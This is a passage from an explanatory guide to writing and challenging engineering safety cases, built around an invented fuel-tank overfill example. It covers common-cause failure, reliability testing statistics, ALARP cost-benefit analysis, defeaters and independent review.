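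Claim 1.2 has no evidence, so the company can't yet assert the top claim. In GSN it would carry a hollow diamond. The test might show that the trips stop the petrol in time only at a lower flow. When evidence falls short of a claim and no better evidence exists, SCSC advises weakening the claim and revising every claim above that depends on it. The company would then have to limit claim 1.2 to flows up to that rate and add the same limit to the context of the top claim, and operators would have to obey it on every fill. The company could instead change the equipment and test again.

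Owners of an old plant may have decades of evidence before anyone writes an argument. SCSC also describes how to work from the bottom up, by asking what each report demonstrates and combining the answers into larger claims. It recommends this only for people experienced in building such arguments. A writer who knows which conclusion the company wants could easily read more into the reports than they contain.

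### Product and process

Claim 1.2 is about the product, specifically what the trips do. A company can also make claims about the process, meaning how something was designed, built or tested. For example, it might claim that the supplier followed IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, and that a qualified technician installed the trip.

Both statements could be true even if the trip does not protect the tank. If the installation drawing put the second sensor slightly above the rim, a qualified technician could follow it exactly, and the petrol would overflow without touching the sensor. Good processes make such mistakes less likely, but to know whether this trip works, a reviewer needs to see where the sensor is and what happens when petrol reaches it. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* classifies the process followed and the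 competence of staff as indirect evidence. SCSC notes that people often find indirect arguments unconvincing on their own.

Compliance with a standard has further weaknesses. SCSC points out in its guidance that standards often leave room for interpretation, and that a company can meet the letter of a standard but not its intent, or apply the standard outside the field it was written for. SCSC concludes that showing compliance is never enough alone, though a regulator or customer may still require it.

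An argument about the product still needs some process evidence, because a test report is reliable only if the test was done properly. A reviewer should ask who carried out the test, what instruments they used, and whether anyone checked the results. Claim 6 relies almost entirely on process evidence, because nobody can prove that the list of hazards is complete.

SCSC's solution is to keep three arguments separate but linked. The risk argument contains only claims about the system and its parts. A confidence argument gives reasons to believe particular steps in the risk argument, and a conformance argument shows that the company met a standard. When writers mix them, they tend to include anything that might bear on safety, and the reader loses track of how the company controls each hazard. In the tank's argument, the supplier's certificate would move to the conformance argument and claim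 6 to the confidence argument, with claim 6 linked to the point where the risk argument relies on the hazard log.

### Common faults

Writers often attach evidence directly to a claim without giving the reasoning. In one of SCSC's examples, the writer claims that a plant meets a requirement for "defence in depth" (several layers of protection) and cites only the plant's design as evidence. The design may well support the claim, but the reader has to work out how. The writer should add the missing claim, for example that three independent systems can each shut the plant down. A reviewer can then ask whether the three systems are independent, which they might not have thought to ask if they had seen only a reference to the design.

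Other claims are too vague to be false. No test result could contradict "the trips respond in a timely manner", because the writer can call any measured time timely. SCSC lists "timely" among the words that mean little without a definition, along with "appropriate", "effective" and "normal". Claim 1.2 avoids this problem because the flow either stops before the petrol reaches the rim or it doesn't. A claim can also be clear but too weak to matter. "The company has identified some hazards" may be true, but it hardly helps anyone decide whether the tank is safe.

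Assumptions are easiest to miss inside a calculation. An analyst who multiplies the failure probabilities of the two trips assumes that the trips fail independently. SCSC gives an example in which a writer records the absence of shared failures as context, as if it were background information about the system. Marking it as an assumption shows the reader that the argument depends on it and that nobody has supported it. For the tank, the HAZOP team had already asked whether the trips share a valve or power supply. Until someone answers, the company has no good reason to assume independence under claim 1.3.

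The last fault is to write "all identified hazards are mitigated" and refer the reader to the hazard log, as in the cases Kelly described. The tank's argument also goes through the hazards in the log, which is a good strategy, but it gives each serious hazard its own claim and evidence. It also argues separately that the search for hazards was good enough, because "identified" excludes any hazards the company failed to find.

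### Questioning each layer before building the next

These faults are easiest to fix before the next layer of the argument depends on them. Hawkins thinks engineers already have all the notation they need and the problem is how they use it. Writers look for evidence to support a conclusion they have already chosen, start the case after the design is finished, or treat it as paperwork.

Hawkins's remedy is to pause Kelly's method after each layer. The writers list the serious reasons why that layer might be wrong, which other engineers call defeaters, and deal with them before going further. They can show that a challenge is mistaken, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, or add an operational argument that sets out what users and maintainers must do. They can also arrange to monitor the system in use for contrary evidence. Independent reviewers later look for challenges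 the writers missed, and the work resumes whenever the system or its use changes. Hawkins would record the challenges and answers outside the main argument, so that readers can follow the argument and still see what the writers considered.

He demonstrates the method on a simplified insulin pump. In the first draft, the writers claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use because its makers have dealt with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. They then notice that the design document may not match the pumps that leave the factory, that patients may modify the pump or use it in unplanned ways, and that the hazard log may be incomplete. Some patients had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps, so the writers add allergy to the log and give it its own claim. To address misuse, they call for training and audits, though some of the results will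 exist only once patients have the pump.

The answer to a challenge can also be weak. Hawkins dismisses the worry about modified pumps because tests before release show that the pumps are tamper-proof. SCSC's guidance, which uses a similar imaginary pump, answers the same worry partly by saying that patients are trustworthy and that nobody has reported a modification. Neither point shows that patients couldn't modify the pump, and those who did might not report it. SCSC's other answer, that the pump's built-in checks would probably detect tampering, is stronger because someone could test it.

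Hawkins has not yet validated the method, but plans to apply it to more complex systems and have independent developers assess it. In the pump example, he chose both the hazard missing from the first draft and the experience that revealed it, so the example can't show how often a real team would find what it had missed.

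## Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough

The tank's argument gave no values for P, the chance that both trips fail when a fill runs past its stop level, or Q, the chance that an overflow then explodes and kills someone. Suppose the company has since tested both trips at the highest flow, and each stopped the petrol in time. It still has to show that they will do so often enough. Its engineers estimate that each trip has a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 100, meaning that it fails 1 out of every 100 times it is needed. They also estimate that 1 overflow in 10 explodes and kills someone. Both figures are invented for this example.

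### One assumption decides the result

If the trips fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. With 0.2 dangerous fills a year, the rate of fatal explosions is 0.2 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.000002 a year, which is one fifth of the target of 0.00001.

But two trips at the same terminal have a lot in common. One technician may set both sensors too high from the same wrong drawing, or the same deposit may jam both floats. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and usually allow for it with a beta factor (β), the fraction of each trip's failures that come from a shared cause. If each trip fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is:

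βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability that a single shared cause makes both trips fail, and the second is the probability that they fail separately at the same time. If a tenth of each trip's failures share a cause, the sum is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108, and the rate of fatal explosions is 0.2 × 0.00108 × 0.1, or about 0.000022 a year. That is about twice the target for the tank, although each trip is as reliable as before.

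| Assumption | Chance that all trips fail | Fatal explosions a year | Meets 0.00001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trips, independent | 0.0001 | 0.000002 | Yes |
| Two trips, β = 4% | 0.00049 | 0.0000098 | Just |
| Two trips, β = 10% | 0.00108 | 0.000022 | No |
| Two trips, each twice as reliable, β = 10% | 0.00052 | 0.0000104 | Just misses |
| Three identical trips, β = 10%, shared cause disables all three | 0.0010 | 0.000020 | No |

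A third identical trip hardly helps, because whatever disables the first two disables it as well. The result depends on whether β is above or below about 4%, and the company can't find that out from its own tests, because with monthly tests of both trips a shared failure would turn up about once in 83 years if β is 10%, and about once in 208 years if it is 4%.

The estimate therefore has to be based on what the trips share, which is why the HAZOP team's question about the valve matters. If both trips close the same valve, and the valve causes half of each trip's failures, β is at least 50% and the tank misses its target by a factor of ten.

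### What a run of successful tests can show

The company also needs evidence that each trip fails no more than 1 time in 100. If a trip fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the tests are independent and resemble real fills. A trip that fails 1 time in 100 would pass 100 tests in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so 100 passes are weak evidence that a trip fails less often than that.

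Engineers usually require enough tests that a trip which fails 1 time in 100 would have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all. That requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, which is 298.1. After 299 tests without a failure, engineers say they have 95% confidence that the trip fails no more than 1 time in 100. With monthly tests on one trip, this takes about 25 years. If the trip fails once along the way, the company needs 473 tests in total, which takes 39 years. To show that the failure probability is no more than a small value p, the company needs roughly 3 ÷ p tests without a failure.

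If the two trips are the same model, the company could pool their tests and finish in half the time. But the similarity that justifies pooling the tests also weakens the case for treating the trips' failures as independent.

Testing the two trips together would avoid having to assume that they fail independently. With Q at 1 in 10, the target allows both trips to fail on at most 1 dangerous fill in 2,000. Showing this directly would take about 6,000 monthly tests, or 500 years.

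The results also apply only to the test interval that produced them. A trip that seizes stays seized until somebody tests it, so if the terminal moved from monthly to yearly tests, the trip would be out of action for about twelve times as much of the year.

### Software and one failure in a billion hours

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers use a failure rate per hour. At a rate λ, the chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3 ÷ λ. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a company would need about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

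Aviation authorities set this requirement for catastrophic failures in airliners. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that it isn't absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But it is hard to show that software meets it. Software fails when particular inputs reach a mistake in its design, not because it wears out, and engineers have no good theory for predicting how often such failures will happen.

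Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a stated degree of belief and revises it as results arrive. An observer with no initial opinion who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An observer who concludes from the same test that the program has an even chance of surviving a million hours must essentially have believed that before the test.

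Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In one military control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a company that fixes its program after a failure can't simply resume the old count of successful hours.

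Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, came to the same conclusion that same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years to produce a single failure. They then considered a popular way to avoid this problem, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system uses the majority output. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs and run once a second. The chance that at least two fail together in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million if they fail independently, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if they don't.

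Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on 27 separately written versions of one program, using a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. Using separate versions still improves reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. Finding out how much requires measuring the joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing one extremely reliable program. Estimating β for the tank presents the same problem.

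Airliners have nevertheless had a good safety record. This is consistent with the 1993 papers, which argued that engineers might achieve such reliability but couldn't know they had until the product had seen a great deal of service. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that accidents to modern aircraft have come from flawed safety requirements, not from a failure to check that the system met them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements had not dealt properly with a fault in a single sensor. A long run of tests against the wrong requirement would therefore have given false comfort.

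### Later replies

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on the 1993 work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject any fixed limit on how low a software failure probability anyone can justify. Many people had taken that work to set the limit at about 1 in 10,000. The probability a company can justify depends on the system, which may be a few lines of code or a national air traffic network, and on how much testing the company can do. Fast computers can now simulate very long test campaigns. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is correct.

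Another reply is to combine the tests with what engineers already know. This is risky if an assessor has to state a complete set of prior beliefs, because invented details can strongly affect the answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds the least favourable result consistent with those beliefs.

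The same idea works for one of the tank's trips. Suppose the design evidence justifies 80% confidence, before any tests, that the trip fails no more than 1 time in 1,000. The least favourable reading is an 80% chance that it fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 and a 20% chance that it fails just over 1 time in 100, which is bad enough to make the claim false but good enough to pass many tests. After n passes, the confidence that the claim is true is at least:

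(0.8 × 0.999ⁿ) ÷ (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% confidence after 173 tests, or about 14 years, instead of 299. If the design evidence justified only 50% confidence, the company would need 326 tests. The company has to state its starting belief, so a reviewer can ask what supports the 80%. The method still relies on a statistical model of the tests, and Salako and Muhammad warn that even small correlations between test results can change the answer significantly.

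A company can also claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that an airliner may make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had flown over 62 million times by 2014. No test programme could justify confidence in that many flights in advance, but one could justify confidence in a small fleet's first six months. Those six months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet. This works only if somebody is prepared to stop the expansion when a failure occurs.

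### Figures that come from elsewhere

Few companies can wait 25 years, so most of the numbers in a safety case come from other sources. Each source can provide good evidence but has a typical misuse.

**Safety integrity levels.** The standard IEC 61508 grades protective functions by how reliable they have to be. For functions needed no more than once a year, the levels are:

| Safety integrity level (SIL) | Probability of failure on demand |
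|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The tank's two trips together must fail no more than once in 2,000 demands, which is in the SIL 3 range. With a β of 10%, they fail about once in 925, which is only SIL 2.

People misuse the levels by treating a supplier's certificate as a measurement. A certificate usually covers one component, while the level applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. If a SIL 3 sensor is connected to a valve that sticks 1 time in 50, the trip will fail at least 1 time in 50. For software, the standard recommends stricter development practices at higher levels, but following them doesn't establish a failure rate. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users still hadn't agreed on what such compliance proves. Even if a supplier's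 development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should still give it a 1 in 12 chance of failing next time, according to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula.

The estimate that 1 in 10 overflows would explode (Q) has to rest on expert judgement, because the terminal has never had an overflow. It has to come from people who know the site's ignition sources, its weather and who works near the tank. If they learn what figure the case needs before they choose one, it may influence their estimate. If the trips were independent, the tank would meet its target even with Q as high as 1 in 2. With a β of 10%, Q would have to be below about 1 in 22, and an analyst who knows this may well find reasons for 1 in 25. To guard against this, the company can have several experts separately write down a range and their reasons before anyone runs the calculation.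 It can also ask them questions whose answers it already knows, to see how often their ranges contain the right answer.

**Generic failure data.** Handbooks give average failure rates for common components, based on records from many plants. Littlewood and Strigini identify two sources of error in applying these rates to a new item. The sample may not represent the population it came from, and the new item may not belong to that population, as when engineers applied figures for ordinary shutdown valves to very large ones. People typically misuse handbooks by citing the lowest figure from several. A reviewer should ask which liquid the valves handled, how often their owners tested them, and whether "failure" meant failing to close or closing when they shouldn't. The company should also plan to correct the figure once it has its own records.

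A supplier's record of ten million hours at other sites without a dangerous failure is weak evidence that its trip is reliable. A trip is idle nearly all the time, so one that has seized adds hours to the total just as a working one does. It is more useful to know how many tests and real demands the trip has met, and whether customers would have reported any failures. The record may also come from an earlier version of the trip or from easier conditions.

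A good operating record from another setting may add little confidence, even when the new setting is easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle moving from a setting where 14% of situations are difficult to one where 9% are. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting and none in the old, the calculated confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 0.899.

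### Whether to fit a different second trip

Suppose the company replaced the second trip with a different type that had its own sensor, power supply and valve, and that this removed the shared cause entirely. The rate of fatal explosions would fall from 0.000022 to 0.000002 a year, a cut of about 0.00002. If an explosion would kill five people and the tank has 25 years of life left, the new trip would prevent 0.00002 × 5 × 25 = 0.0025 deaths on average. HSE values preventing a death at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices (*Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated November 2026), so the benefit is about £5,660.

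Because the ALARP test requires gross disproportion, analysts multiply the benefit by a disproportion factor before comparing it with the cost. The law doesn't fix the factor. ONR cites John Locke, a former head of HSE, who suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two when the risk is low, rising to about ten when it is higher. For major-hazard sites, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives a factor of at least one or two near the broadly acceptable level and at least ten at the boundary with the unacceptable region.

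| Disproportion factor | Spending the factor would justify |
|---|---|
| 2 | £11,320 |
| 3 | £16,980 |
| 10 | £56,600 |

If the new trip costs £30,000 to buy, install and maintain, the decision whether to fit it depends on the factor chosen. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* does a similar calculation for an explosion that would kill 20 people. It uses a factor of ten and leaves the company to justify anything smaller.

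The £5,660 is also too low, because it counts only deaths. HSE expects the benefits to include avoided injuries and, where relevant, avoided emergency service and evacuation costs. The company should also subtract its own savings from the cost of the trip. If an explosion would destroy £50 million of its plant, the expected saving is 0.00002 × 25 × £50 million, or £25,000, which reduces the net cost of the trip from £30,000 to £5,000.

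A company that doesn't want the trip can bias the calculation in several ways. It can count the full cost of a shutdown already planned for maintenance as part of the trip's cost. It can say that the tank will close in five years, which cuts the benefit by four-fifths, and then keep it open. For nuclear plants, ONR may accept an argument from short remaining life only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. The easiest way to bias the calculation is to assume that the existing trips are independent. That assumption lets the tank meet its target, and it also makes the new trip appear to remove no risk, so any price looks disproportionate.

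Even an honest cost-benefit sum is rough, because estimates of how often an accident happens may, according to HSE, be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A quote slightly above £56,600 therefore wouldn't be a convincing reason to refuse. Neither HSE nor ONR accepts such a sum as a complete ALARP argument. Nor do they accept it as a reason to reject established good practice, unless the alternative is at least as effective. If good practice for such tanks calls for a fully separate trip, the company should normally fit one without doing the sum.

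The company may have to reduce the risk further even if the tank meets its target. Suppose a careful study found that β was 4%, so the tank just met the target. A different second trip would still cut the risk by about 0.000008 a year, which is worth about £2,200 over 25 years, or £22,000 with a factor of ten. If separating the trips cost £5,000, the company would probably have to do it.

If β were 10% and the new trip cost £200,000, the company might reasonably argue that the trip was not worth the money. But the tank would still miss the target, so the company couldn't honestly assert claim 1. It would have to find a cheaper improvement, limit the tank to about 90 fills a year, or openly defend a weaker target.

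## Trying to refute the case before relying on it

The terminal's engineers have spent months arguing that the tank is safe. They know the plant well, but they also want the argument to succeed, and they chose the evidence for it. Before the company relies on the case, someone should try seriously to prove it wrong.

### Why authors find what they look for

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out, notice and remember information that supports existing beliefs. SCSC describes how this and related biases can affect a safety case. An engineer who expects a trip to pass may read an ambiguous result as a pass. The engineer may also check the instrument for faults if the trip fails, but not if it passes. An author who has spent years on a case may dismiss a growing number of failures in service because they contradict the original calculation.

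SCSC attributes confirmation bias in safety cases to the way they are usually defined, as well as to psychology. The definitions require a convincing case that the system is safe, so authors collect evidence for that conclusion and rarely build the opposing case, which in court would be a second lawyer's job. SCSC wants the dutyholder to consider both cases, whether in one document or two. Nancy Leveson wants certifiers to try to show that the system is unsafe, but SCSC worries that looking only for evidence of danger would replace one bias with another.

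The research behind these warnings is thin. SCSC takes its list of biases from general psychology and doesn't measure how often they distort safety cases. To counteract confirmation bias, one group of researchers asked analysts to rate separately how sufficient and how insufficient each item of evidence was. Graydon and Holloway (2016) report in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that the group's evidence for this remedy was its own preliminary experience of using it.

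### Listing the reasons for doubt

*Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, makes the search for errors part of the argument. Their approach, which they later named eliminative argumentation, comes from Francis Bacon by way of the twentieth-century philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Confidence in a claim grows as people eliminate reasons for doubting it, and a favourable result counts only if it eliminates one of them.

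*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) recounts Cohen's example of Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Bees returned to food on a piece of blue card, but they might have recognised the card's shape or smell. Repeating the experiment a hundred times would not have ruled this out, but changing the shape and smell could. Similarly, 299 successful tests of a trip in mild weather do not show whether it works in a hard frost.

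Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater, or reason for doubt, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim (Tweety may be a penguin). An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is wrong (Tweety may be a bat). An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may not follow even though the evidence is right (Tweety may be a bird too young to fly).

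For a safety case, the procedure is:

1. For each claim, look for a counterexample.
2. For each item of evidence, look for reasons why it may be inaccurate or may describe something else.
3. For each inference, look for circumstances in which the supporting claims are true and the conclusion is false.
4. Remove each defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system. Record any that remain as residual doubts.
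5. Challenge the answers in the same way, until nobody can raise a further doubt worth pursuing.

Goodenough and colleagues try this on the keypad of an imaginary medical device. The original argument is that the key markings are unambiguous because a design review found no ambiguities and the logs contain no user errors. They find six defeaters, including the possibility that the reviewers examined an old design, and treat four as eliminated. The other two, which were not apparent from the original argument, are that the trial's users or their conditions of use may have been untypical.

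If four of six doubts have been removed, Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6 and call it a Baconian probability. Graydon objects to treating such counts as a measure of confidence. In one of the group's examples, the same claim and evidence score either 1|2 or 3|4, depending on how the analyst divides up the doubts. Cohen ordered his tests by importance and used the results only to rank hypotheses. A count instead treats all doubts as equal, so a company could remove nine trivial ones, leave a fatal one, and report 9|10. Goodenough and colleagues themselves advise looking mainly at the doubts that remain.

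### Challenging the tank's two trips

Claim 1.3 in the tank's argument limits the chance that both trips fail together. Suppose the company gives this claim to two engineers who had no part in writing the case, along with the wiring drawings and the technicians' job sheets:

| Part of the argument | Defeater | What the engineers find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The trips have already failed together | No joint failure in the records | Removed, but the records are short |
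| Evidence | The tests don't show the trips as a real fill would find them | The job sheet tells the technician to clean the float before testing it | Upheld: test again without cleaning |
| Inference | One power failure disables both trips | Both use the same power supply, but each has its own valve, which springs shut when the power fails | Partly removed: test at low voltage too |
| Inference | One kind of deposit jams both sensors | Both trips use the same design of float sensor | Upheld: change a sensor or revise the estimate |
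| Inference | Lightning destroys both trips | Both have surge protection, which a direct strike could overwhelm | Residual doubt |

The answer to the first defeater is weak because joint failures are too rare to show up reliably in a few years of monthly tests.

It also helps to challenge the answers. For the shared power supply, the answer is that the valves close if the supply fails completely. But a supply that weakens without failing might hold the valves open while the sensors stop working, and a test with the power switched off wouldn't reveal this.

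A company should leave a doubt unresolved only if the system would be acceptably safe even if the doubt were justified. Suppose lightning would destroy both trips and leave the valves open once in 10,000 years. The damage would go unnoticed for half a month on average, until the next test, so the chance that both trips are out of action at a given moment would be 0.0001 ÷ 24, or about 0.000004. With 0.2 dangerous fills a year, 1 in 10 of which would explode and kill someone if both trips failed, this adds about 0.00000008 fatal explosions a year. That is less than 1% of the target, so the company can record the doubt and leave it unresolved.

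It can't do the same with the sensors, because the tank misses its target if a tenth of each trip's failures share a cause. Replacing one float with a different type of sensor on its own power supply would answer the objection but raise new ones. The old test records wouldn't apply to the new sensor, and the installer might mount it too high.

### A stricter version

Bloomfield and Rushby include defeaters in their own method, Assurance 2.0, which sets a higher standard for the argument. The smaller claims in each step must guarantee the larger one, and authors must put any conditions this requires into a separate side-claim and support that too. For the tank, "no single cause disables both trips" would become a side-claim with its own evidence. Authors must refute every defeater or accept it as a residual risk, and they keep the refuted ones on file so that later reviewers can see which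 doubts have already been considered.

Assurance 2.0 also separates what a test measured from what the company wants to conclude. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, suggest comparing how likely the evidence (E) would be if the claim (C) were true and if it were false (¬C), for example with:

log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | ¬C)]

Suppose we want to know whether a trip's float moves freely. The button test bypasses the float, so a pass is equally likely whether the float is free or jammed. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, its logarithm is 0, and a pass adds no support. If the technician instead raises the float with liquid, a free float might pass 99% of the time and a jammed one 1%. The ratio is then 99, so a pass is strong evidence that the float moves freely.

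Bloomfield and Rushby accept an argument only when it is "indefeasible", meaning that they can't think of any credible new information that would change their judgement. This test still depends on what the assessors can imagine, and few would have imagined the Buncefield explosion before it happened.

### Fallacies, and whether reviewers spot them

Reviewers may find more defeaters if they know the common mistakes. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, selected 33 from general works on logic and sorted them into eight groups. The tank examples here are invented:

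| Group | What goes wrong | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The claim supports itself | The trip is reliable because it is a high-reliability trip |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material hides a weak point | Forty pages on the sensor's design and one line on its tests |
| Fallacious appeals | An authority or comparison has no bearing on the claim | Most terminals use this arrangement |
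| Mathematical fallacies | The author misuses statistics | Twenty passes prove a failure rate below 1 in 100 |
| Unsupported assertions | The author gives no evidence | There are no other hazards |
| Anecdotal arguments | The author generalises from particular cases | The trip worked when a fill ran late last year |
| Omission of key evidence | Something essential is missing | Each trip works, so the pair is safe |
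| Linguistic fallacies | A word is vague or changes its meaning | "Tested" means a button press on one page and a real rise in level on another |

Greenwell and colleagues left out deliberate deception, because they assumed that safety arguments don't contain it.

Before compiling the list, two of them independently read three real cases. The first was for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, and they found 29 fallacies in its nine pages of diagrams. In most of these, the evidence didn't support the claim above it. For example, one claim was that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of the four statements supporting it were only that someone had specified parts of the programme. The second case was for a Swiss radioactive waste store, and its 22 pages contained two fallacies. The third covered the whole of European airspace. Its two pages contained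 14, including the inference that the airspace is safe if each region is safe, which ignores what happens when controllers in one region hand an aircraft over to the next.

The sample is small, and the two airspace cases were preliminary. The reviewers also judged only the reasoning, so a high count doesn't mean the system was dangerous.

The two reviewers often disagreed. In the first case, one found 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four were the same, partly because one reviewer stopped marking a mistake that kept recurring. But each also found two ambiguous passages, and they chose different ones. In the Swiss case, one reviewer found nothing. A company that hires a single reviewer should therefore expect to miss problems that a second would find.

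Reviewers may also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students rated the strength of conclusions on a five-point scale and later rated some of them again. The two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, depending on the type of argument. The students may not represent professional assessors, and the experiment didn't test whether they could find planted errors. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and engineers would look for fallacies with and without the taxonomy.

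Software might eventually help with this search. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) set out to automate part of it in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, because manual review requires expensive expertise. A program could plausibly detect a circular argument, but it couldn't detect that a technician cleans the float before every test unless someone gave it the job sheet.

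### Putting a number on confidence

A manager who receives a long list of doubts may ask for a single figure. Many researchers have proposed ways to calculate one. Typically, assessors rate each item of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings step by step into a score for the top claim. This score measures belief in the argument, not the equipment's probability of failure on demand.

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods and constructed counterexamples to nine. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that didn't lend itself to a counterexample. In one test, they imagined a system with 21 hazards and strong evidence that engineers had dealt with each. The method rated the support for safety at 0.801. When they replaced the evidence for one hazard with very poor evidence, the rating fell only to 0.765, and the argument still passed. Then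 they treated 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The rating dropped to 0.079, and the argument failed. An author could therefore improve the score by splitting up well-controlled hazards.

In another method, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from about 90% to 86%. Yet an assessor who thinks the list is almost certainly incomplete has little reason to trust any conclusion that depends on it.

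Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people should calculate a score only after dealing with the defeaters and judging the argument sound. They would reject an argument with a 0.1% side-claim before calculating anything. With 85% confidence in the list and 90% in the controls, they would multiply the two to get 76.5%. They call the regrouping example contrived, because hazards usually divide naturally and smaller pieces of evidence deserve less confidence.

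They have also stopped recommending their own earlier formulas for general use. One multiplied together the confidence in each supporting claim, and a more cautious one added up the doubts. With 95% confidence in each of the tank's six main claims, the first gives 0.95⁶, or about 74%, and the second gives 100% − 6 × 5%, or 70%. Each added claim lowers both figures, even if it makes the argument stronger. The new method therefore uses different formulas depending on whether the claims cover separate parts of a problem or provide different reasons for the same conclusion.

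This answers the most extreme counterexamples, but it leaves the hardest decision to the assessors. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their new formulas, like most others, aren't very sensitive to one weak claim among many, so someone must already have rejected that claim. Graydon and Holloway want evidence that different assessors reach similar scores, that equally good arguments for the same system score about the same, and that systems with lower scores have more accidents. Handling a set of counterexamples doesn't establish any of this. A score can help a company decide which part of its argument to strengthen next, but it would be a poor reason to start filling the tank.

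### Who should do the challenging

The company's authors should look for defeaters as they write, but someone independent has to look as well. The standard for airliner software, DO-178C, requires more independence as the consequences of failure get worse. According to Rushby (2017), the standard requires independence for 33 of 71 objectives at the most critical level and for 5 of 26 at the level with the fewest objectives.

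An independent reviewer should report to someone who doesn't gain from a quick approval. At the terminal, that rules out the manager responsible for getting the tank into service. That manager also shouldn't choose the reviewer, set the fee or write the reviewer's appraisal. A director responsible for safety across the company would be a better choice, provided the reviewer can also go to the board.

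Independent review is of little use if the reviewers are incompetent. In one of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, two incompetent engineers work separately, one writing a hazard log and the other checking it. They have attended the right training, and their employer keeps records of their competence, which show that they have none. The method could still rate the log's trustworthiness "very high", because its questions are about whether the records exist. For the tank, the company needs reviewers who understand level sensors, the statistics of rare failures, and how operators actually run a fill. It could check candidates by asking what they found in earlier reviews and what changed as a result.

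Reviewers also need the raw evidence. A summary might report that both trips passed every test, while the job sheet shows that the technician cleaned the floats first. Reviewers should be able to choose which records to open, watch a test, and talk to the technicians without their manager in the room.

If the reviewer finds a serious defeater, the company shouldn't fill the tank until someone has resolved it, so the reviewer needs the authority to delay the first fill. Senior management may sometimes have good reasons to disagree, but whoever overrules the reviewer should sign a written explanation.

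That explanation belongs in the safety case, next to the reviewer's objection, so that the regulator and later reviewers can read both. Staff also need a way to raise smaller worries. The software company BlackBerry QNX describes programmers who noticed that colleagues didn't always publish new results from an automatic code checker after changing the code. This bothered them, but it didn't seem serious enough for the company's safety reporting system, and they had no other way to raise it. The company says its new assurance case uncovered more than twenty previously missed problems. This is a supplier's account of its own work, but it suggests that asking staff what bothers them is an easy way to find defeaters.

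A company can get independent review from three kinds of people, who differ in what they know and what they can do:

| | Internal assessor | Paid third party | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the plant | Usually the best | Depends on the time and access the contract allows | Limited if each inspector covers many sites |
| Experience of other plants | Often little | Often wide | Often wide |
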